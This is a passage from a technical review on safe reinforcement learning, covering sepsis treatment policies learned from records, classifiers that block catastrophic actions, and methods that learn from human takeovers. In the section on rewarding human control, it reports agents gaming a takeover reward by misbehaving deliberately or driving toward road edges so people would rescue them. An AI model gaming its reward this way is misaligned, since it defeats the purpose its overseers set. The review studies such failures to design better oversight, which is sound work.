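Most medical work of this kind concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Clinicians treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) but disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a program that learned doses from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions.

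The program assigned each patient to one of 750 states every four hours and chose from 25 treatments, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise. The program used the records to estimate how patients move between states, then computed the best treatments from that model rather than through Q-learning updates. On records from 128 other hospitals, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the program's policy at 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

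### Objections to the evaluation

A few months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had criticised both kinds of evidence in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using policies they trained on sepsis records from the same database. Their co-authors included Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who also worked on the AI Clinician.

The value estimate relies on importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. A patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of

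π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

where π_e is the new policy's probability of giving the recorded treatment and π_b is the clinicians'. If the policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, a single disagreement reduces the weight to zero. With 60% agreement at each step, only 0.13% of patients would match over 13 steps. Gottesman and colleagues found that 25 of their 3,855 test patients had any weight, and those patients had much shorter stays than average. If none of the 25 had suffered some particular harm, a true rate of 11% would still be consistent with the data at the usual 95% level.

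The AI Clinician's evaluation included far more patients. It also assigned a total probability of 1% to the treatments that the AI Clinician did not recommend, so no patient's weight was exactly zero. But if clinicians chose the recommended treatment 60% of the time and one alternative 40% of the time, a patient who received the alternative once would have a weight about 1,600 times smaller than a patient who always received the recommended treatment.

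The matching patients may also be unusual. One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others Gottesman and colleagues compared, because it counted only patients who had received neither drug, and they were already less ill. Severity of illness also distorts the link between matching doses and low mortality. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that recommends small doses will appear to match the survivors. When Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graphs for random treatment and for no treatment, the curves had the same shape.

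Their learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher, which had no record of bad outcomes because doctors had hardly ever tried it on such patients. Restricting the maximum is meant to prevent this error.

### What the records leave out

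Confounding arises when something missing from the records influenced both the expert's decision and the outcome, and neither more data nor a better algorithm solves it. Suppose the floor at B is wet half the time, and the robot slides off on 40% of wet crossings but never on dry ones. The drivers look at the floor and cross only when it is dry, but the records don't include the floor's condition. Even a million recorded crossings will contain no falls, so the robot values the short route at 9. It then crosses in all conditions and falls on 20% of crossings.

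Batch-constrained Q-learning allows the crossing because drivers made it, and conservative Q-learning is unlikely to lower the crossing's value much if it is common in the data. In medicine, the missing information may be a clinician's overall impression of the patient. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* gives this example and says that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is rarely true. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm this assumption, so researchers have to ask clinicians whether the data include everything they act on.

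### Offering several treatments

One response is to leave the final choice to someone who can see the floor. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had the program recommend every treatment that is nearly as good as the best:

π(s) = {a : Q(s,a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s)}

V*(s) is the value of the best action, and ζ is the fraction of that value the designer is willing to lose. For the robot at A, ζ = 0.15 gives a threshold of 0.85 × 9 = 7.65, so the program offers both routes, and an engineer who knows about the falls can pick the long one. At B, the program offers only "forward".

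If the clinician picked the worst option on the list every time, a 5% loss per step could add up to almost half the total value over 13 steps. Tang and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum in the update target with the minimum over the recommended set, so that each Q-value reflects the worst allowed choices later on. They proved that this works when no state can recur and no reward is negative. With a large ζ or γ, learning sometimes failed to converge.

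Using records of 20,940 sepsis patients, Tang and colleagues allowed only treatments that clinicians had given at least five times in a state. With ζ = 0.05, half of the states had more than one recommended treatment, and healthier patients had more options on average. The definition fails for patients whose expected value is negative, roughly those more likely to die than survive, because no treatment can reach the threshold. (If V* is −20, the threshold is −19.) In some states, the program also rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equal to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that either choice led to a similar outcome. Confounding could produce the same result, and a clinician could not tell from the list which explanation was correct.

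### Flagging treatments to avoid

Finding the best treatment requires good estimates for all the alternatives, whereas a warning about a bad one requires only evidence about that treatment. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, trained a Q-function, Q_D, with a reward of −1 for death, zero for everything else and no discounting. If it is accurate, −Q_D(s,a) is the lowest probability of death that any later treatment can achieve. A dead end is a state where this is 1 for every treatment. Their safety rule limits how often a policy may choose each treatment:

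π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a)

The rule is weaker than a ban, since it allows a treatment with at least an 80% chance of leading to death to be used up to 20% of the time. If the robot slides off on one crossing in five, it may take the short route on 80% of runs, and it would then fall on 16% of all runs. Using Q_D to measure harm separately from the task reward is more useful than the rule itself.

A second network estimated the chance of recovery, and the program raised a red flag when both estimates crossed a threshold. For Q_D the threshold was −0.25, well short of the value for certain death. At 24 hours before death, the program flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours, it classified 2.7% of those patients as being in dead ends, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. The test group had 2,660 survivors and 282 deaths, so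 if the 48-hour rates apply to the whole group, the program flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived.

Fatemi and colleagues trained both networks with a standard deep Q-learning method, without either of the offline remedies, and acknowledge that extrapolation error probably remains. Q-values that are too high would make their method fail to detect dangers. They had not tested the flags at another hospital or asked clinicians to review the treatments the method advised against.

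### Clinical limits and tests with physicians

*MedGym*, the benchmark in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a safety cost that counts how many of up to three clinical limits a patient exceeds at each decision. The main limit is on blood lactate, which rises when organs get too little blood. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tests a pessimistic offline method and measures safety by how closely its doses match the clinicians', so a dose that repeats a clinician's mistake would count as safe. The review *Corticosteroids in septic shock* recommends that any future advice on these drugs follow guideline-based eligibility rules and be supervised by a clinician.

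Two studies used only past records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues applied conservative Q-learning to steroid doses and checked the result on a second database (*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, 2026). Lee, Tang and colleagues designed a training procedure meant to minimize disruption to clinical work (*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, 2025).

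Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, did test advice on physicians, though with written cases. Their program compares each patient with similar past patients and does not use Q-learning. On past records, importance sampling rated its policy above the clinicians' overall, but its advantage disappeared in some groups of complex cases. They then gave 228 critical-care physicians complex cases and one of three kinds of advice, and counted how often they chose a treatment that an expert panel had rated best:

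| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice differed significantly from no advice, but the single recommendation did significantly better than the list of options to avoid, which is discouraging for dead-end flags. The list of options to consider, which resembles Tang and colleagues' sets, didn't significantly help either. When the program wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Physicians who saw a single poor recommendation often improved it, and estimates from past records would not include this effect.

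None of these studies tested a learned treatment policy prospectively, by using it to treat new patients and tracking the results. Sivaraman and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that existing evaluations had studied the advice in isolation or measured whether clinicians accepted it. The closest prospective evidence concerns TREWS, a program that detects sepsis but doesn't choose treatments. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts within three hours than when they did not. Because clinicians chose which alerts to act on, confounding could affect that comparison too.

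## Blocking dangerous actions, first by a human and then by a classifier

Past records can't show how an agent will behave once it acts for itself. If the agent has to learn by acting, a person can watch it and veto dangerous actions. The person must be able to recognise a dangerous action before the agent carries it out, but doesn't need written rules or a model of the environment. However, deep reinforcement learning takes millions of steps, far more than anyone can watch. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person block actions for a few hours and then trained a classifier to take over.

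### From human vetoes to a classifier

The scheme is meant for catastrophic actions, which the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is still learning may drive too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. The scheme has three stages:

1. A person watches every step. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward. The program stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it.
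2. The game pauses while a neural network learns to predict these labels.
3. Once the network does well on examples held back from its training, it replaces the person. It then checks every action permanently, even after the agent has mastered the task.

Suppose the delivery robot proposes a sideways step at B. The person moves it forward to the goal, and the robot receives −20 instead of 10. With α = 0.5, Q(B, sideways) drops from 0 to −10. The robot learns that the step is bad without falling, because the penalty counts against the action it proposed.

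The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 and blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Since a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the task.

In tests on three Atari games, two authors oversaw the agent for about 4.5 hours with the game slowed down. The classifier then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

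| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Agent | Result under the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | A3C | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | Double DQN | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | A3C | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

In the main experiments, only the Space Invaders agent was value-based. It used Double DQN, a version of DQN that picks the best next action with one network and takes its value from another, which reduces overestimates. The other agents used A3C, which adjusts its policy directly and has no Q-function. Saunders and colleagues also applied the Pong classifier to a Double DQN agent and to an A3C agent that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The classifier blocked every catastrophe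 for both agents, so a classifier trained on one agent can protect another.

The agent could avoid each of the three catastrophes at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier. A shield built from a formal model can check that far ahead, but this classifier evaluates only the current action.

Road Runner was the hardest case because its catastrophes were more varied. An early classifier worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight, because the agent had reached states that the classifier misclassified. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. At the lower rate, 16 million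 frames would still include about 1,600 deaths.

### Why penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues also trained comparison agents that received the penalty but were free to carry out the action after the initial period of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward an agent could collect in an episode. In Space Invaders, reward clipping limited it to −1. Catastrophes became much rarer in all three games, but the rate never appeared to approach zero.

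One possible reason is that A3C picks its actions at random according to learned probabilities, so it will occasionally pick a bad one. Another is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on new data. To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues took a trained Pong agent, whose catastrophic actions the classifier still blocked, and counted its attempts per episode:

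| How the agent picks actions | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by learned probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while learning continued did not, which suggests that the agent was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30%.

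A3C has no replay buffer, so this test doesn't directly show what happens in a Q-learner. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) found the same problem in DQN. Updating one Q-value in a table doesn't change the others, but every update to a network can change the values of other states. Once the agent has learned to avoid an accident and the old examples of it have dropped out of the buffer, nothing keeps the value of the dangerous action low.

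Their simplest example is a player on a hill who earns more reward the higher he stands, but falls off if he goes too far. A DQN agent soon learned to stop short of the edge. As training continued, it switched to always moving toward the edge and kept falling off periodically.

Recent evidence also suggests that forgetting depends on the buffer. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents on four simulated parking tasks in turn, with 500,000 steps for each. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost the first skill as soon as the task changed. SAC, which had a buffer of one million steps, kept it until about step 1.25 million, by which time new data had replaced half of the steps from the first task. A bigger buffer only partly solves the problem, since *Forgetting is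 Everywhere* (2025) found that very large ones bring back outdated steps and slow learning.

Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling the catastrophes more often, but this did no better than plain DQN. They succeeded with a separate classifier, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. They trained it on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states and never discarded the dangerous ones. The agent subtracts λF(s′) from its update target, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

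Suppose the fear model gives B a score of 0.75 and λ is 2. The short route is then worth 9 − 1.5 = 7.5, less than the long route's 8.1, so the robot stays off the ledge. An ordinary penalty for falls would not change the robot's route on a dry floor. The fear model's score can be far higher than the true risk of a fall because dangerous states make up half of its training data.

With the fear model, agents on the hill stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, they scored higher and died less often than plain DQN. In Seaquest, they also scored higher but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues proved that the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε if the best policy spends no more than a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states. The fear model is trained on catastrophes that have already happened, whereas Saunders and colleagues trained their classifier on attempts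 that a person blocked.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a classifier as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples of such attempts. The person's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

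The middle number was low because the agent had only just started learning. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. If the overseer had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of watching around the clock. A safer or faster-learning agent can therefore require more human time, because it provides fewer examples of what to block.

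An agent can also learn to avoid only the part of a danger it has encountered. In Space Invaders, after a person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, so it never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that covering all three would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, they estimated that it would take a year or more.

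Checking the classifier also takes human time. If it catches all 120 catastrophes in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 catches without a miss, or 110 hours of watching at the Pong rate. Even then, the test would provide little evidence about states the agent hasn't reached yet.

### Getting more from each label

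A model of the environment can make the labels more useful. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, trained a network to predict the next state and reward, and used it to plan the agent's early actions. A person blocked dangerous actions for the first 1,000 steps, and a classifier then took over. Successful runs from the planning phase gave a second agent, which was not value-based, a head start. These are the catastrophes during training in two small grid worlds:

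| Training method | Grid with fire | Island surrounded by water |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 162 | 188 |
| Plain agent with classifier | 54 | 157 |
| Agent with learned model | 49 | 100 |
| Agent with learned model and classifier | 7 | 22 |

Planning also reduced the classifier's false alarms on the island, but the figures from Prakash and colleagues don't support their claim that it helped the classifier catch more dangerous actions. Averaged across four amounts of training data, the classifier caught 98% of them with planning and 98.5% without. After 1,000 steps, the classifier trained with planning caught every dangerous action in its test, yet the agent it protected still ended up in the water 22 times.

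*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) also learns a model from recorded behaviour and combines it with human feedback. This reduced unsafe behaviour in training about tenfold compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Total unsafe behaviour could come close to zero if the people who make the recordings stay safe themselves.

More recent blockers use a learned model to predict where actions will lead. The filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. A classifier marks which predicted states are failures, and a learned safety value indicates whether the robot can still avoid them. The filter could catch mistakes that lead to failure only several steps later, but it depends on the model predicting accurately.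 *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that such a model can predict unrealistic outcomes in situations its training data didn't cover.

Compression can also give a safe state and an unsafe state the same description, so the filter can't distinguish them. In tests reported in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), the filter blocked the fewest safe actions and the robot reached the most goals when the filter used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

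Another way to save time is to begin with demonstrations, so that the person has less to correct. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues trained a simulated drone to land on a small platform by copying a person. The person then watched it fly and took over when it went wrong. This drone performed better than one trained on demonstrations alone and needed 32% less data on average. It learned only by imitation, without estimating values. Goecks and colleagues also describe a value-based design by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations. The resulting steps go into the replay buffer of a Double DQN agent.

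### Agents that ask for help

Saunders and colleagues suggested that a person could take breaks if the agent called them when it needed help, but pointed out that the agent would have to call every time it met a new kind of catastrophe.

In theory this can work. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, studied an agent that asks a mentor what to do whenever its situation is unlike those it has seen. They proved that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero, even if some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state roughly applies in similar states, and that the agent can measure how similar two states are.

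The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on the average shortfall after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Cutting the bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10. This is a worst-case bound, so real agents may do much better.

Experiments have been less encouraging. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 19 games and robot tasks in which a trained agent meets unfamiliar conditions and can hand control to a simulated expert for a penalty. The agent never works with the expert during training, so it has to judge from its own experience when to ask. The paper compares 23 methods, including asking when the agent is unsure of its action and asking when the scene looks unusual. No method came first in more than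 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. In 10 environments, a policy trained with access to the expert and the test conditions did substantially better, so current methods could improve a lot. The benchmark measures reward minus the penalty for asking and does not measure safety separately. An agent that asks only when its Q-values are uncertain would also miss harms that the reward leaves out, such as the delivery robot's falls.

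### Automating the overseer

Most work on the labour problem in 2026 concerns real robots. It usually starts from HIL-SERL, in which a person takes control whenever the robot needs correcting (a later section covers its results). *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue, uneven reaction times and wages as reasons constant supervision is impractical. Its system, AutoSERL, replaces the person with rules based on a single demonstration. For example, if the robot's hand strays more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path, the program can steer it back. In the paper's tests, AutoSERL needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

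*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the human effort goes into attempts that are safe but have stopped making progress. Its system intervenes when a learned value estimate stagnates or falls. It reduced the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%.

A newer version chooses between three controllers: the robot's current policy, a program that steers it back toward a demonstration, and a program written around the structure of the task. The chooser is itself a Double DQN agent, which learns during training which controller works best in each situation. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, compared it with the earlier systems on five tasks:

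| System | What triggers a correction | Training steps under human control | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | A person | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | Rules from one demonstration, with human backup | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene | Value estimates learned beforehand, with human backup | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | A Double DQN agent, with human backup | 0.8% | 89.7% |

The robots still needed as much help as before, since people and programs together controlled 56% of the training steps in UniIntervene++. Success fell to zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues removed the task-specific program, so some of the operator's work has become programming. The percentages count only the steps that a person controlled, whereas the labour formula for Atari counts every step that a person watched. A person still had to be ready to stop the robot, and most of the remaining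 human takeovers came early in training, when the robot's untrained policy could lead it into unsafe states.

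## Human takeovers as training signals for the Q-function

Blocking a dangerous action doesn't show the agent what to do instead. If the person takes the controls, the agent also gets a short demonstration in the kind of situation it was handling badly. The rest of the time, the person watches without intervening, which suggests that the agent's actions are acceptable.

Suppose the engineer follows the delivery robot with a joystick. The robot drives down a corridor to A, turns onto the ledge and is about to step sideways at B when the engineer takes over and drives it forward to the goal. The takeover shows that stepping sideways was wrong and moving forward was better. The engineer did not take over earlier, which suggests that driving down the corridor was fine. It is less clear whether turning onto the ledge was a mistake, because the engineer may object to the ledge itself or only to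 the sideways step. The methods in this section treat the turn differently, so some teach the robot to avoid the ledge and others teach it to cross.

### Sorting the steps around a takeover

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning, which sorts recorded steps into three groups and attaches a constraint to each group. Its Q-values are costs, so the agent picks the action with the lowest value.

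1. Steps the agent took well before a takeover were good enough, so Q(s,a) ≤ 0.
2. Steps it took just before a takeover were bad, so Q(s,a) > 0.
3. While the person was in control, the person's action a_h was the best one available, so Q(s,a_h) < Q(s,a′) for every other action a′.

Training penalises each broken constraint by the size of the violation. If turning onto the ledge counts as bad but Q(A, short) is −0.3, the loss is 0.3 and training raises the value. (As published, the losses are all zero if every Q-value is zero, so an implementation needs a margin or some other way to rule that out.)

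The designer has to decide how many steps count as "just before". With a window of one step, only the sideways step counts as bad. A two-step window also includes the turn onto the ledge, so the robot learns to take the long route. Spencer and colleagues used the last 15 steps, about 3 metres of driving, because that was their car's planning horizon.

The method needs this window because a bad label doesn't automatically lower the Q of the steps that led there. The journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), explains that this Q is only a score and, unlike the true Q-values in Q-learning, does not have to be consistent from one step to the next.

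The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car. To learn a right turn without collisions, the car needed human control for 311 of 1,120 steps. HG-DAgger, which imitates the person's actions during takeovers and discards everything else, needed it for only 223 of 560 steps. However, HG-DAgger learned mostly from sudden recoveries, and its car weaved along the track with steering about 60% jerkier than the first method's. Spencer and colleagues showed that an agent that copies recoveries perfectly can still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require them.

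In simulation, the car learned best when the expert intervened neither too much nor too little. An expert who took over at the slightest error kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, and one who rarely took over gave it too little guidance.

### Why rewarding human control fails

Q-learning's update can pass information back to earlier steps without a fixed window, but it normally needs a reward. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, explain why neither of the two obvious rewards works: +1 for each action the person takes and −1 for each action the person overrides.

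The −1 cannot be used because the update requires the next state. The agent never carried out the overridden action, so that state is unknown, and trying the action to find out could be dangerous.

The +1 is usable, but it teaches the robot to seek takeovers. When the engineer drives the robot forward from B, that step earns 1, so Q(A, short) becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Taking the long route without help earns nothing, so the robot heads for the place where the engineer will have to take over. It also gains by keeping the engineer in control for longer, since five steps of human control are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.1. In a preliminary experiment by Peng and colleagues, the agent learned nothing useful however much help it received. They attribute this to the reward, which the agent could maximise by always misbehaving so that the person always took control.

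### Charging the agent for takeovers

Human-AI Copilot Optimization, or HACO, deals with this by giving takeovers a cost. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, train two value functions without any task reward. The first, Q, represents what the person prefers. Whenever the person overrides the agent's action a_n with a_h, training minimises

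Q(s,a_n) − Q(s,a_h)

which lowers the value of the agent's action and raises that of the person's. An update with no reward term then spreads these values to other states. The second function, Q_int, predicts the total cost of future takeovers. The actor chooses actions with a high Q and a low Q_int, and it also gets a bonus for varied behaviour, as in SAC.

The agent pays only at the first step of a takeover, and the cost depends on how far its action differed from the person's:

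C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (|a_n| |a_h|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions. The cost is 0 if the actions point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite, such as accelerating when the person brakes. The cost does not depend on the strength of the actions, so an agent that brakes gently when the person brakes hard has a cost of 0.

Stepping sideways at B is at right angles to moving forward, so the takeover cost is 1. If the robot would still step sideways half the time, turning onto the ledge has an expected takeover cost of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Once the robot reliably moves forward at B, the engineer no longer needs to take over and the cost falls to zero. HACO's takeover cost therefore discourages turning onto the ledge only while the robot still needs help there.

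Li and colleagues tested HACO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates new roads with traffic and obstacles. A person controlled about 28% of the 30,000 training steps, which took roughly 50 minutes. Driving alone on unseen roads, the agents reached their destination 83% of the time. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Success on unseen roads |
|---|---|
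| Full method | 83% |
| Person takes over less often, for longer | 40% |
| Same cost of 1 for every takeover | 0% |
| No cost for takeovers | 0% |

Without a cost for takeovers, the agent drove straight toward the edge of the road, where a person had always rescued it during training. With the same cost for every takeover, it stayed at its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to slow human reactions. By the time a person takes over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed cost then punishes the correction. The cosine term reduces the cost when the agent's action is close to the person's. Some of these experiments ran only once, but chance probably doesn't explain an agent that never succeeds.

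Human supervisors usually rescued the car by slowing it down, so the trained agents also drove slowly and often gave way at junctions.

### A penalty when the takeover begins

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has intervened at the right moment, but the agent should learn to avoid the situation rather than copy the braking.

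Their method therefore bases the reward only on when the person takes over. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. An ordinary off-policy algorithm then trains on all the data, including the person's steps. They used RLPD, a version of SAC designed to combine earlier data with new experience.

When the engineer takes over at B, the penalty goes to the step that brought the robot there. Q(A, short) becomes −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, while the long route, where nobody intervened, is worth 0, so the robot learns to stay off the ledge. If the engineer had intervened at A, before the robot could turn, the penalty would have gone to the step into A, which was not a mistake. RLIF therefore suits people who react slightly late, as they usually do when the machine takes many steps per second.

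A robot that stands still gets a reward of 0, the same as one that makes its delivery. The engineer therefore has to take over when the robot stalls as well as when it is in danger, or it may learn to do nothing.

Most of the tests used simulated experts. Each had one policy for acting and a separate value function for judging the agent. It took over with a probability of about 95% if its own action was clearly better by that judgment, and about 5% otherwise. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, an expert that could reach only about 10% of the reference score trained an RLIF agent that scored 64 out of 100. HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's actions, scored 29. But when the takeovers came at random, RLIF scored only 28, so its advantage depends on an expert with good judgment. (The next section covers how people really time their takeovers.)

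The introduction's claim that the method is "2-3x better" than the best DAgger-style methods also seems generous. In the main results table, the method's scores, averaged over expert levels, are 1.4 to 2.1 times those of the best such method.

Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance, succeeding every time after about 20 minutes. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds of practice. Luo and colleagues didn't measure safety in these results, and they left the dangers of exploring under supervision to future work.

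### Proxy value propagation

In proxy value propagation, or PVP, Peng and colleagues avoid the problem of rewarding takeovers by setting the Q-values directly. The critic minimises

[Q(s,a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s,a_n) + 1]² + [Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′)]²

The first two terms apply only during a takeover. They train the Q-value of the person's action toward +1 and the Q-value of the agent's proposed action toward −1. Neither term uses the next state, so both can be computed even though the agent's action was never carried out. The third term applies to every recorded step, including those the agent took alone. It is the usual Q-learning loss without the reward, and it spreads the +1 and −1 labels to states where nobody intervened.

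Suppose that this time the engineer takes over earlier, at A, and that the last two cells of the corridor are F and then E. With γ = 0.9, training works backwards as follows:

1. At A, the robot proposes the short route and the engineer steers it onto the long one. Training fits Q(A, long) to +1 and Q(A, short) to −1.
2. The robot drove from E to A by itself, so this step has no label. Its target is 0.9 × max(1, −1) = 0.9.
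3. The robot also drove from F to E by itself. The target for that step is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If F also has a side passage with a value of 0, the robot will continue toward A, where it now takes the long route. One takeover has given it useful values in two cells where the engineer did nothing. (These are the values if the labels fit exactly. The third term also applies to the person's steps, so Q(A, long) usually settles somewhat below 1.)

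The maximum in the second step discards the −1, so the label makes the robot avoid the short route at A but not A itself. This is a problem if the engineer takes over only once the robot is at B. Training then fits Q(B, forward) to +1 and Q(B, sideways) to −1, so Q(A, short) becomes 0.9. If the robot has completed the long route without any takeovers, that route has no labels and is worth 0, so the robot learns to take the ledge and cross it properly. Given the same takeover, RLIF would teach the robot to stay off the ledge.

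This calculation applies to the DQN version of PVP. In the TD3 version, the actor's choice replaces the maximum, so a −1 can spread backwards until the actor stops choosing the overridden action. Peng and colleagues also advised participants to drive the first one or two episodes themselves. If the engineer did this on the long route, Q(A, long) would also get a +1 label, which would counteract the pull of the ledge.

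PVP thus makes takeovers somewhat attractive, as the failed reward scheme does, but it limits how attractive they can become. Under the reward scheme, a takeover accumulates value with every step. PVP fits the value of each of the person's actions to 1 however long the takeover lasts, so the step leading into it has a value of about 0.9 at most. This may be why PVP agents don't collapse in the same way, even though PVP doesn't penalize takeovers separately.

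Expanding the first two terms shows how PVP relates to HACO:

Q(s,a_h)² + Q(s,a_n)² + 2 + 2[Q(s,a_n) − Q(s,a_h)]

The last part is twice the loss that HACO took from conservative Q-learning. Training can always reduce that loss further by widening the gap between the two values, so the values can grow without limit. The squared terms in PVP's loss prevent this. The difference seems to matter most when people give extreme commands. Participants using a gamepad tended to push the stick all the way, and HACO agents trained with one never reached their destination on MetaDrive's test roads, while PVP agents reached it 92% of the time.

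The squared terms have a drawback when the agent proposes exactly what the person does during a takeover. Both labels then apply to the same Q-value, and the loss is smallest when that value is 0, so the agent gets no credit for being right. HACO's loss is zero in this case and does not change the Q-value.

### Results in CARLA

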